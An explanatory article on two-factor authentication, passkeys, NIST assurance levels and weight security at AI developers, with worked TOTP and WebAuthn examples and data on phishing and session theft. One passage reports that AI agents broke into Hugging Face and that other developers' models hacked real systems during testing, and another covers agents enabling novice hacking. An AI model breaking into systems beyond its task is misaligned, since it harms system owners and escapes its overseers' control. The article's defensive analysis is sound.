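# Two-factor authentication and security baselines for access to AI systems

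## Accounts, keys and model weights: what has to be protected

Two-factor authentication requires two different kinds of proof to sign in, such as a password and a code from a phone. A security baseline is the minimum set of safeguards that every system of a certain class must have. AI companies now need both to protect an unusually wide range of things: subscribers' chat histories, the secret keys that programs use to call a model, models that only vetted customers may use, and model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up the model itself. The theft of a chat account usually harms one person, but someone who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely without going through its developer.

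### The basic vocabulary

Authentication means checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it more narrowly, as a person proving "possession and control" of one or more authenticators tied to an account. An authenticator is something used to provide that proof, such as a password, a phone app or a small hardware key. The narrower definition is more accurate, because a sign-in to Anna's account shows only that whoever is at the keyboard controls her password and phone, not that the person is Anna.

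The next step is authorization, the decision about what an authenticated person or program may do. Software usually makes this decision by looking up attributes such as job or team. Authentication and authorization can fail separately. An intruder who logs in with Anna's password has defeated authentication, whereas authorization fails if Anna herself can open payroll files she should not have access to because someone set her permissions incorrectly.

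Proof of identity comes in three kinds, called factors: something a person knows (a password), something a person has (a phone or a hardware key) and something a person is (a fingerprint or a face). Multi-factor authentication, or MFA, requires at least two different kinds. A password plus a PIN does not qualify, because NIST treats a PIN as a password made of digits. A hardware key can qualify on its own if it works only after its owner touches a fingerprint sensor. After a successful sign-in, the site gives the browser a session token, a secret that keeps the user signed in on later pages, so anyone who copies the token can get into the account without presenting any factors.

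Phishing lures people to a counterfeit site so that they type their secrets into it. A sign-in method is phishing-resistant if the counterfeit site receives nothing that would work on the real one, even if the victim is fooled.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its task requires. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies the rule to both users and processes acting for them, which matters when AI agents do the work. *Critical Controls*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that an administrator keep two accounts, a privileged one for administration and a less privileged one for everyday use. It also suggests "just-in-time" access, which opens a privileged account only for a set period.

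Three more terms recur in security rules. A control is one specific safeguard, such as requiring a second factor for administrators. A baseline is a set of controls. NIST publishes low-, moderate- and high-impact baselines for US federal systems, based on how much harm a failure could do, and each organization then adapts its baseline to its own needs. Engineers also use "baseline" for a snapshot of a system's hardware and software at a given moment, and NIST's *control baseline* entry lists both meanings. Hardening a system means closing access that nobody needs and tightening what remains. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for the security of open-source software, quotes a narrow NIST definition of hardening, which covers patching flaws and switching off nonessential services, but prefers a wider one that includes anything that reduces vulnerabilities.

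Hardening is generally done before a system goes into operation, whereas detection works on a running system, according to *Harden*, a page in MITRE's public catalogue of defensive techniques. AI developers do not always harden systems first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened the environments those models were already running in.

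### Four ways in

The most familiar way into an AI system is a user's account. OpenAI introduced stricter optional sign-in for ChatGPT because, according to *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), an account gathers sensitive personal and professional context over time and sits at the center of connected tools. An intruder can read what the owner asked, which for a journalist may include the names of sources. The intruder can also act through the owner's connected tools, since an assistant with access to a mailbox or a code repository follows instructions from whoever has signed in. A ChatGPT login also gives access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

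Developers connect through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program use another. Their software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that anyone who holds it can use. Usually no person is present to type in a code or touch a sensor, so the second factor that protects a chat account does not protect the key. Someone who steals a key gets computing that somebody else pays for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that rate, the bill for a million requests of a thousand tokens each, which a program can easily send, would approach $5,000. The developer's logs will also attribute the thief's requests to the key's owner.

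A partner's access to a restricted model is a newer target. Developers withhold some models from the public because of their capabilities, especially in finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI's April 2026 plan relies less on limiting what such models will do and more on verifying who uses them. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the model released with the plan, is deliberately more permissive for vetted users. This makes secure sign-in especially important, because an intruder in a vetted partner's account can use the dangerous capability and will meet fewer refusals than with a public model. The partner's own staff and suppliers add to the risk. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview partly through access that one of them had as a contractor.

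Some of the developer's own employees can also reach the machines that hold the weights. RAND focused on protecting weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since exceeded. Rebuilding a model means paying for the computing, data and research again. Running a stolen copy requires only enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights.

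The developer also can't supervise a stolen copy of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that the thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version at scale. Resetting a password, cancelling a key or expelling a partner prevents further damage, even though it can't undo earlier damage, but a company has no equivalent step for copied weights.

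The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts offers limited reassurance, because most intrusions by the best-resourced attackers go undetected for years. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

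### Who attacks

RAND sorts attacking operations by their capabilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same scale to another secret, the research know-how behind the models. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
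| Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools and servers |
| Crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| Insiders (same category as syndicates) | Far fewer resources | Varies | Far less | Legitimate access to sensitive systems |
| Leading state groups | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
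| Top-priority state operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

The strongest states can run $10 million operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve billion-dollar operations for a handful of targets.

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defense against either costs about the same, but it concedes that the necessary measures only partly overlap. The two threats differ greatly, because a syndicate has to get past the sign-in page, while a bribed employee can sign in with every factor valid. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) focuses on insiders, who may be working with a foreign government or a criminal group, and lists unauthorized copying of the weights among the main harms they could do.

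The table has no row for automated AI agents, which also cast doubt on its existing rows. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) revisited hacking exercises they had earlier given to human volunteers. The volunteers had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and almost never solved the harder exercises. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on models available to anyone in April 2026, solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. An amateur with $1,000 could pay for that fifty times over. The researchers stress that no defender was watching and responding, so the result applies more to neglected systems, which are the ones amateurs attack, than to well-guarded ones.

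An AI agent can also break into systems without a criminal directing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

No single set of controls stops all of these attackers. Phishing-resistant sign-in stops a criminal with a fake login page, but not an employee who has taken a bribe. Requiring a second person's approval makes the bribe less useful, but doesn't help against someone who exploits a flaw in the access system itself or carries off a storage device. RAND lists 38 techniques for stealing weights, in nine categories, and warns that strong defenses against one category do not protect against the others. Probably only states can carry out eight of the 38. Others use cheap equipment,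 such as a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

Basic protections matter against every attacker. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could use exposed passwords and keys, exploit faulty settings, or talk someone into helping. These methods rely on defenders' mistakes. Measures that might stop a determined state include isolated, shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, which would be excessive for people using an AI system for everyday tasks. RAND therefore defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, and a developer can choose a different level for each thing it protects.

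The people, time and budgets in the table are definitions that RAND set in consultation with experts. Its estimates of which attackers could carry out each of the 38 techniques are judgments, and RAND used them to help decide which safeguards belong to each security level. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study and combined the opinions it received on each technique into a score, which is a conceptual "center of mass" and not a true average. The experts agreed much more about what amateurs, criminals and insiders could do than about what states could do, so the scores for states are the least certain.

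### One working day

Dorota is a researcher at an AI developer, both invented for this example, and the company's rules are partly based on what OpenAI has published about its own. At 8:50 she opens her laptop and touches the fingerprint reader (identity). This unlocks a cryptographic key inside the laptop, which she uses to sign in to the company's central sign-in service (identity). The one touch supplies two factors, because the laptop is something she has and the finger is something she is. Her browser receives a session token. For the next hour and a half she reads mail and edits a design document. Each application accepts the token, then checks whether her role allows her to open what she has requested (permission), so she can't open another team's project folder.

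At 10:30 Dorota needs an unreleased model for an experiment, and her usual role does not include it. She finds the model in an access tool and requests a role that does. The policy for that role requires a second person's approval, so a colleague reads her request and approves it until six o'clock. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes an access tool in which GPT-4 suggested a narrow role in place of a broad one and people checked the suggestion. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights and restricts outgoing network traffic around them.

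She submits the job at 11:00. The computing cluster requires her fingerprint again, to confirm that she is still the one at the keyboard (identity), and checks that her new role allows a job on this model (permission). The job then runs under a service account, which belongs to a program, instead of Dorota's own account. The storage system checks the service account's credentials (identity) and then its right to read the weights (permission). The job loads the weights into the chips' memory. Dorota receives the model's answers but never the weights file.

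After lunch the model writes code for the experiment, and the code tries to download a package from the internet. The sandbox, a sealed-off environment for untrusted code, blocks the download (permission). OpenAI tightened this kind of isolation in August 2026 to keep one compromised job from opening a path by itself to the internet or to other internal networks. At three Dorota has to change a cluster setting, so she signs in to her separate administrator account (identity), which lets her do that task and little else (permission).

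A criminal who had bought Dorota's password would have been stopped at 8:50. If Dorota herself had taken a bribe, she would have passed every identity check that day, and the first real obstacle would have been the colleague at 10:30. Her temporary role expires at six and she goes home, but the job keeps running under its service account until four in the morning, with nobody present to use a fingerprint reader.

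## One-time codes and push prompts

Most people do not sign in to AI systems with a fingerprint and a built-in key, as Dorota does. According to OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, account holders can choose a code from an authenticator app, a push notification approved on a trusted device, a six-digit code sent by text message or WhatsApp, or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key that works only on the site it was made for. Codes and prompts stop nearly every attacker who has only a password. They do much less against an attacker who can get the user to share a code or approve a prompt, because either works just as well for the attacker's sign-in.

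### Three ways to use a phone as a second factor

When a site uses text-message codes, it checks the password and then texts a random numeric code to the phone number on file. The user types the code into the sign-in page, and the site checks that it matches. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires the code to have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and be accepted only once. A matching code proves that the user controls the phone number, but not that they have the phone.

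An authenticator app calculates codes on the phone instead of receiving them by message. During setup, the site displays a QR code that contains a secret key, and the app stores the key. The app and the site then each calculate the same code from the key and the current time, so the app works without a network connection. The drawback is that the site has to keep a copy of every user's key, and a thief who stole those copies could calculate everyone's codes.

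With a push prompt, the site sends a request to an app on the user's registered phone, and the user taps to approve it. Some versions show a number on the sign-in page that the user has to type into the phone. NIST no longer accepts prompts where the user only has to compare two numbers and tap "yes", because people tap without comparing them.

### How an app calculates its codes

The algorithm was published in two stages. M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, also known as RFC 4226, defined how to turn a secret and a counter into a short code. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, or RFC 6238, replaced the counter with the clock:

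T = floor((current time − T0) / X)

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T)) mod 1,000,000

The current time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970 (UTC). T0 is normally 0 and X is normally 30, so T goes up by one every 30 seconds. K is the shared secret. HMAC-SHA-1 combines a secret with a message to produce 20 bytes that nobody can predict without the secret. Truncate reduces those 20 bytes to one number, and "mod 1,000,000" keeps that number's last six digits.

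The two documents include test values for programmers to check their software against. The secret is the text "12345678901234567890" (a real one would be random), and the time is 59 seconds.

1. **Counter.** 59 divided by 30 is 1.97, which rounds down to 1.
2. **HMAC.** The secret and the counter 1 give 75a48a19d4cbe100644e8ac1397eea747a2d33ab, where each pair of characters is one byte in hexadecimal (base 16).
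3. **Truncation.** The last byte is ab, and its second character, b, stands for 11. Counting from zero, the four bytes that start at position 11 are c1397eea. Setting the first bit to zero changes c1 to 41, and 41397eea in ordinary decimal notation is 1,094,287,082.
4. **Remainder.** Dividing by 1,000,000 leaves 287082, the code on the screen.

One second later the counter becomes 2 and the code changes to 359152. The algorithm must drop the first bit because processors differ on whether a leading 1 marks a negative number. The HMAC output determines the starting position, which therefore varies from code to code.

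M'Raihi and colleagues concluded that seeing many earlier codes gives an attacker no significant advantage over guessing at random. The attacker therefore has to steal the secret, guess, or obtain a code while it is still valid.

### The odds of guessing

M'Raihi and colleagues approximate the chance of a successful guess as

s × v / 10^d

where s is the number of codes the site accepts at once, v is the number of tries and d is the number of digits. Sites usually accept more than one code because people type slowly and clocks drift. The *TOTP* document recommends allowing for at most one 30-second step of delay, which makes two valid codes at any moment, the current one and the previous one. A single guess then has a 2 in 1,000,000 chance.

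NIST caps consecutive failures at 100 per account, after which the site must disable the authenticator. If the site accepts both the current and previous six-digit codes, an attacker who uses all 100 tries has a 2 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 5,000, chance of guessing a valid one. If it also accepts the code before those, the chance rises to 3 in 10,000. With eight-digit codes, the 1 in 5,000 chance would fall to 1 in 500,000.

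Six-digit codes are safe only because the number of guesses is capped. Without the cap, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 347,000 tries, which takes less than an hour at 100 tries a second. The cap has to cover all of an account's sign-in attempts together, or the attacker could open many sessions and guess in parallel. For codes sent by text message, NIST adds that requesting a new code must not reset the count. But the cap applies to each account separately, so a criminal with working passwords for 5,000 accounts who made 100 guesses on each could expect to get into about one of them.

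### How the right code reaches the wrong person

Attackers can get a one-time code much more easily by asking the victim for it than by guessing it. In relay phishing, the victim types a password into a counterfeit page, and the attacker immediately enters it on the real site. When the real site requests a second factor, the counterfeit page does too. The victim enters the code from their phone, and the attacker uses it before it expires. Google's *New research* (2019) shows one such attack, which checked the password in real time before requesting the text-message code.

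A one-time code expires quickly, but an attacker needs only seconds to relay it to the real site. Limiting the code to a single use doesn't help either, because the attacker uses it first. The underlying problem is that the code isn't tied to a particular site. An authenticator app can't read the browser's address bar, so it shows the same six digits whichever site the user is visiting.

Push prompts have the same weakness. The attacker's sign-in triggers a real prompt, and the victim approves it, believing the sign-in is their own. Requiring the victim to type a number into the phone doesn't prevent this, because the fake page can display the number from the real page. NIST therefore classifies one-time codes and all phone prompts as not phishing-resistant.

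Simple prompts can also fail without a counterfeit page. An attacker who already has the password can trigger repeated prompts until the user approves one to make them stop, which NIST calls an "authentication fatigue" attack. Requiring the user to type a number does help here, because a user who isn't signing in has no number to type. NIST also recommends limiting how many prompts a site sends after the last successful sign-in.

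SIM swapping works only against codes sent over the phone network. A criminal tricks the mobile carrier into moving the victim's number to the criminal's SIM card, and then receives the victim's codes. The victim doesn't need to make a mistake. NIST classifies text-message and voice codes as restricted and advises sites to check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or number transfer, before sending one. App codes are unaffected because they depend on a secret stored in the app, not on the phone number.

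### Google's study of hijacking attempts

The most detailed public data on how often these attacks succeed are from 2018. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) matched records of stolen passwords and known attacks with three months of Google sign-ins. When a sign-in looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof of identity, and the researchers counted how often hijackers supplied it. Their sample included 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting specific people, across 214 accounts.

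The table gives the share of challenges that hijackers did not pass, with 95% error margins in percentage points.

| Proof requested | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Authenticator-app code | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Push prompt | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Hardware security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Two cases, both stopped |
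| Last sign-in location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |

Prompts protected accounts better than text-message codes against both phishers and targeted attackers, and the differences are too large to be chance. The researchers suggest several reasons. Google's prompt showed the device and location of whoever was signing in, so the victim could notice something wrong. Text-message codes could stay valid for hours or even days at the time, and some attackers may have taken over the victim's phone number. Within the margins of error, app codes did no better than text messages against phishing. This would make sense if most of the successful phishers were relaying codes, because relaying works equally well on both.

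Some of these percentages overstate the protection because the study counts a challenge as successful whenever a hijacker did not pass it, even if the hijacker never attempted it. Some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked. Among phishers, 38% of those asked for a text-message code and 45% of those sent a prompt skipped it and looked for an alternative. Google did not let them fall back on a weaker type of challenge. OpenAI starts with the most secure method on an account but lets the user choose any other enabled method. An intruder could presumably do the same, so a user who adds an authenticator app but leaves text messages enabled may gain little.

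The targeted column matters most for people with valuable access. Google described "hack for hire" groups that charged about $750 to break into one account and kept trying for more than a month. That price is below the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur. Google estimated that one user in a million faces this level of risk. Researchers at AI developers and vetted users of restricted models are surely overrepresented in that group. A method that fails about one time in four protects them poorly, particularly against an attacker who can try again.

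The study also explains why Google didn't demand a second proof at every sign-in. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged. Among people who had chosen two-factor authentication, 82% passed a text-message challenge, compared with 45% of ordinary users who were on a familiar device and not expecting one.

### Microsoft's study of business accounts

Google's study covers hijackers who had already run into a challenge. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, asked how much MFA lowers the risk for accounts in general. The researchers all worked at Microsoft, which sells the sign-in service they studied. They looked at business accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022.

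The true number of hijacked accounts is unknown because many victims change their password and tell no one. The researchers estimated it with a method that epidemiologists use for underreported conditions. They used a random sample to estimate what share of all compromises specialists had confirmed by hand, then scaled up the confirmed count. From 1,525 confirmed cases among accounts with MFA, they estimated a total of 59,414, or 0.0079% of those accounts. From 15,195 confirmed cases among accounts without MFA, they estimated about 7.1 million, or 1.0071%. The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%.

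That figure compares two groups of accounts that differ in more than MFA. In a business, an administrator usually decides who must use MFA, and an organization that requires it probably also removes old accounts, updates its software and blocks weak passwords. Those habits may account for some of the 99.22%. The figure could also understate MFA's effect, if organizations turn it on because attackers are already targeting them. Meyer and colleagues report no adjustment for such differences. Only an experiment that assigned MFA at random could separate its effect from theirs.

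The bias would have to be very large to change the practical conclusion, though. If the accounts without MFA were five times as likely to be hijacked for other reasons, their comparable risk would be about 0.2%, and MFA would still have reduced it by 96%. A harder problem is that the estimate starts from activity that looked suspicious. The reviewers might never have seen a relay attack that resembled a normal sign-in, and such attacks are the most likely to succeed against accounts with MFA.

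A second part of the study largely avoids comparing different kinds of customers. From 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the researchers picked out 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had demonstrably tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, codes from Microsoft's authenticator app in 0.99% and the app's push notifications in 0.97%. Text messages and the app each stopped more than 98% of the attacks, so the paper's description of text messages as 40.8% less effective makes the difference sound larger than it is. These attackers had a leaked password but were not necessarily in contact with the victim, so the result is probably weak evidence of how well these methods stop relay phishing.

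Neither study can show what will happen once almost everyone uses MFA. In 2022, an attacker who encountered a second factor could move on to one of the many accounts without it. As those accounts become scarce, more attackers have a reason to learn how to get past codes.

### Attacks that get past codes

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) states that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. In Microsoft's data for July 2024 to June 2025, more than 97% of identity attacks were password attacks, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*. Most of these were software trying likely passwords on a huge number of accounts. Almost any second factor stops this, which is why the 99% figure is so high. But that figure describes the usual attack rather than the most dangerous one, because a count of attempts gives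 one automated guess the same weight as a month-long campaign against one researcher.

The remaining 3% or less includes the methods that work on accounts with MFA. According to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), Microsoft's breakdown shows that malware stole session tokens ten times as often as fake login pages captured credentials. A better second factor would not have stopped the token thefts. The ratio is one outlet's reading of a chart and covers only Microsoft's customers.

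Microsoft's incident response team found that 28% of the breaches it investigated began with phishing or social engineering. That figure includes cases where people were tricked into running malware, so it is not a count of relayed codes. Still, it suggests that deceiving people accounts for a much larger share of the damage than its small share of attempts.

The team also saw attackers adopt device code phishing, which doesn't need a fake sign-in page. Televisions and command-line tools often sign in by displaying a short code, which the owner enters on the real site from another device. In the attack, the victim enters a code from the attacker's device on the real site and completes the second factor, which signs the attacker in.

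Microsoft (2026) attributes about 10% of the attack activity it observed against AI workloads on its Azure cloud to identity and credential abuse. Malicious links made up 52%, attempts to bypass models' safeguards through prompts 16%, and abuse of tools and agents 12%. The 10% figure doesn't distinguish accounts with a second factor from those without one. Microsoft's advice has become more specific since 2023, when its researchers urged businesses to turn on MFA by default and considered even text messages far better than nothing. In 2026, Microsoft lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards against cyberattacks.

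## Passkeys and hardware security keys

A one-time code isn't tied to the site where the user types it, so a fake page can pass it on to the real one. A passkey prevents this because its response is calculated using the site's address, and the user has no code to type into the wrong page.

Passkeys are built on WebAuthn, a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The current version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* dates the first version to March 2019 and says the new one ratifies passkey features that browsers have shipped since 2024. WebAuthn is one half of FIDO2, an industry standard whose other half covers the connection between a computer and a separate device, such as a USB security key.

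### Registration and sign-in

In WebAuthn, an authenticator is the device or software that holds the keys. It can be a chip in a laptop or phone, a password manager, or a USB key. The user registers it once with each site.

1. The site sends the browser a random number, the challenge, and an identifier for the account.
2. The browser passes these to the authenticator along with the site's domain name, and the user approves with a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch.
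3. The authenticator creates two matching keys for that site. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site.
4. The site stores the public key with the account.

At each later sign-in, the site sends a new challenge. The browser adds the address of the page that is actually open, the user approves, and the authenticator signs the result with the private key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The site checks the signature, the challenge and the address before it lets the user in. The signature covers two pieces of data:

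signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data + SHA-256(client data))

The plus sign means that one piece follows the other, and SHA-256 is a function that condenses any text into 32 bytes. The client data is a short text from the browser that contains the challenge and the page's address. W3C publishes test values for a sign-in at example.org, in which the authenticator data is 37 bytes long:

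bfabc374…52b2e4b5 | 19 | 00000000

The first 32 bytes, shortened here, are the SHA-256 hash of "example.org". The last four are a counter that some authenticators increase with every signature. The byte between them, 19 in hexadecimal, is 00011001 in binary, and each digit is a yes-or-no flag. The final 1 means the user showed they were present, for instance by touching the device. The other two 1s mean the key may be copied to other devices and a backup exists. The digit for a fingerprint or PIN check is 0, so this signature proves only one factor.

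A criminal who steals the site's database gains little, because public keys can check signatures but not create them. With authenticator apps, the site has to keep a copy of every user's secret. Recording a signature doesn't help either, since the next sign-in uses a different challenge. W3C recommends challenges of at least 16 bytes, which makes them impractical to guess. The site never receives the fingerprint a user scans to approve a sign-in.

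### A real address and a look-alike

Suppose Anna has a passkey for example.com and follows a link to login.examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The page looks exactly like the real one. The attacker who runs it has started a sign-in on the real site and is ready to forward its challenge. Anna is fooled and will touch the sensor whenever she sees a prompt.

The fake page could request a passkey for examp1e.com, but Anna has none. If it requests her passkey for example.com, the browser compares that name with the address of the open page. A page may use passkeys only for its own domain or a parent of it. The real login.example.com can request a passkey for login.example.com or example.com, but not for m.login.example.com or "com". The address login.examp1e.com doesn't belong to example.com, so the browser blocks the request.

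A faulty authenticator might still sign a login request from a phishing site at login.examp1e.com. The real site would reject the signed data because it contains the wrong address, and if the attacker corrected the address before forwarding the data, the signature would no longer match. Forwarding the real site's challenge doesn't help the attacker, because the signature also covers the address.

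This protection assumes that the real site is free of malicious code. W3C warns that such code, on any address where the passkey works, could undo "any and all security guarantees". A passkey for example.com also works on old.example.com, which the company may have forgotten and an attacker may have taken over. The site should therefore check the exact address in the signed data. Malicious code on the page could also replace Anna's public key with the attacker's during registration. The attacker would then have to interfere with every later sign-in, because Anna's own signature would otherwise fail and might reveal the attack.

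### Synced passkeys and hardware-bound keys

Some passkeys stay in one piece of hardware, while others sync to the owner's other devices through a cloud service such as Apple's iCloud Keychain. Both kinds resist phishing, but they fail in different ways.

| Event | Synced passkey | Hardware-bound key |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sign-in page | Nothing usable reaches the attacker | Nothing usable reaches the attacker |
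| Lost or broken device | Copies remain in the cloud and on other devices | The key is gone |
| Intruder in the owner's cloud account | May obtain every synced key | Obtains no keys |
| Malware on the computer | May copy the key and can steal the session | Can't copy the key but can steal the session |

Syncing passkeys makes the cloud account that stores them a target. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* warns that the account's recovery process is a potential weakness, because it can give access to the keys. NIST suggests requiring two factors before a new device can join, and encrypting the keys with a secret that the cloud provider doesn't know. Some providers also let users share passkeys with other people. An employer can prevent this on devices it manages, but a public website has to accept whatever the provider allows. NIST points out that a determined user can share passwords, codes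 and push approvals too.

If someone steals synced passkeys, the owner can't revoke them all at once. Each site holds a different public key, so the owner has to remove the passkey site by site. A company can reduce this work by having employees sign in through one central service.

The owner of a hardware-bound key has to prepare for losing it. WebAuthn has no procedure for backing up private keys, so W3C recommends registering several passkeys on each account. OpenAI warns that a passkey stored on only one device may become unusable if that device is lost, and its optional Advanced Account Security requires at least two secure sign-in methods. NIST advises services to treat a lost or damaged authenticator as compromised and disable it promptly. A user needs only one factor to report the loss, because leaving a stolen key active usually does more harm than disabling a key by mistake.

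For most people who use a chatbot, a synced passkey is probably the better choice, since they are more likely to lose a phone than to have someone break into their cloud account. For an employee who can reach unreleased models, a break-in is the greater risk, so a hardware security key is probably better. A company can also require proof of an authenticator's make and model, which many security keys supply during registration. NIST advises against requiring this proof from the general public, because people whose devices can't supply it would probably go back to methods such as text messages.

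### NIST's three assurance levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sort sign-in methods into three authentication assurance levels, or AALs. US federal agencies must follow the guidelines, and other organizations use them as a reference. The time limits in the table come from NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*.

| Level | Confidence | Methods that reach it | Phishing resistance | Longest session |
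|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | Basic | One factor, such as a password, a text-message code or an app code | Not required | 30 days (recommended) |
| AAL2 | High | A password plus a text-message code, app code, push prompt or security key; a synced passkey with a fingerprint or PIN | The site must offer at least one resistant method | 24 hours (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Very high | A hardware-bound key with a fingerprint or PIN; a touch-only hardware-bound key plus a password | Required | 12 hours (mandatory) |

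A password with a text-message code and a synced passkey both meet AAL2, but only the passkey defeats a relay attack. A company that reports using AAL2 may therefore still be vulnerable to phishing through a fake sign-in page. Federal agencies must require phishing-resistant sign-in from their staff, contractors and partners. They must also use at least AAL2 wherever they make personal information available online, which would presumably include a government chatbot that shows people their earlier conversations.

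Synced passkeys can't reach AAL3, however well the cloud service protects them, because AAL3 requires a key that can't leave its hardware. A synced passkey that requires only a touch counts as a single factor and reaches only AAL1 on its own. A laptop that unlocks a built-in key with a fingerprint can reach AAL3 without a separate USB key if the built-in key can't leave the chip and the hardware has passed FIPS 140, the US government's validation program for cryptography.

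### Stolen sessions

Even a sign-in at AAL3 ends with the site giving the browser a session token. Browsers usually keep it in a cookie, a small piece of data that they send back with every request. *Device Bound Session Credentials* (Helme, 2026) explains that a thief who has the cookie doesn't need to phish anyone or defeat a passkey. The thief can load it into another browser and continue the session. Cookie-stealing software is still developing. *Chrome and Edge browsers hijacked by KREMLIN malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a program that takes both credentials and session tokens.

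Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works. A token copied at a random moment has an average of 15 days left in a 30-day session and six hours left in a 12-hour session. NIST also recommends ending sessions after one hour of inactivity at AAL2 and 15 minutes at AAL3. This protects against misuse of an unattended laptop better than misuse of a stolen token, because the thief's activity resets the timer.

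Under AAL2, after an hour of inactivity, a site may accept the old session token plus a password, without a second factor, until the overall time limit expires. Malware that copied the browser's cookies and saved passwords could give a thief both. AAL3 requires a full sign-in instead.

Device-bound session credentials (DBSC), a newer defense, tie the session to the device. The browser creates another key pair at sign-in and can keep the private key in protected hardware. The site issues a short-lived cookie, and the browser has to use the private key to get a new one. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can't renew it. NIST's *Session Management* allows longer sessions when a site uses this kind of protection.

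Google began a large-scale rollout of Device Bound Session Credentials in Chrome around June 2026, according to *Chrome blocca il furto delle sessioni* (De Pandis, 2026). Belfiore (2026), in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*, reported that Google extended it to Macs in August, where the key is stored in Apple's Secure Enclave chip. Websites must also support it, and few seem to. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, writes that Report URI, a web security service, has offered it at every login since 1 September. As far as Helme could tell, Report URI was one of the first services outside Google to use it in production.

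Device binding doesn't stop malware that stays on the victim's computer, because it can work through the victim's own browser. Ending a browser session may not cut off connected applications either. NIST notes that their access tokens may remain valid long after the user has left.

### Account recovery and weaker methods

An attacker who can't get past a passkey can pretend to have lost it and try to recover the account instead. NIST recognizes four ways to recover an account: a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to the user's email, phone or postal address, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. A service may add its own method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it analyzes the risk and documents the decision.

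If a code sent by email is enough to recover an account, the account is only as secure as the mailbox. The code may have as few as six digits, and an attacker can trick the user into revealing it just like a sign-in code. An attacker can also fool a support agent by calling and posing as a locked-out employee. The passkey's link to the site's address doesn't prevent this, because the caller never uses the passkey.

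A saved recovery code, which some services call a recovery key, doesn't depend on the mailbox or the agent. NIST requires at least 64 random bits, or about 18 quintillion possibilities, compared with one million for a six-digit code. The user keeps the code offline, such as on paper, and the site stores only a scrambled version that can verify the code but not reveal it. Each code works once, and the site then issues another. But a recovery code isn't tied to the site's web address, so a user can be tricked into entering it on a fake page. A second passkey is a safer backup because it resists phishing.

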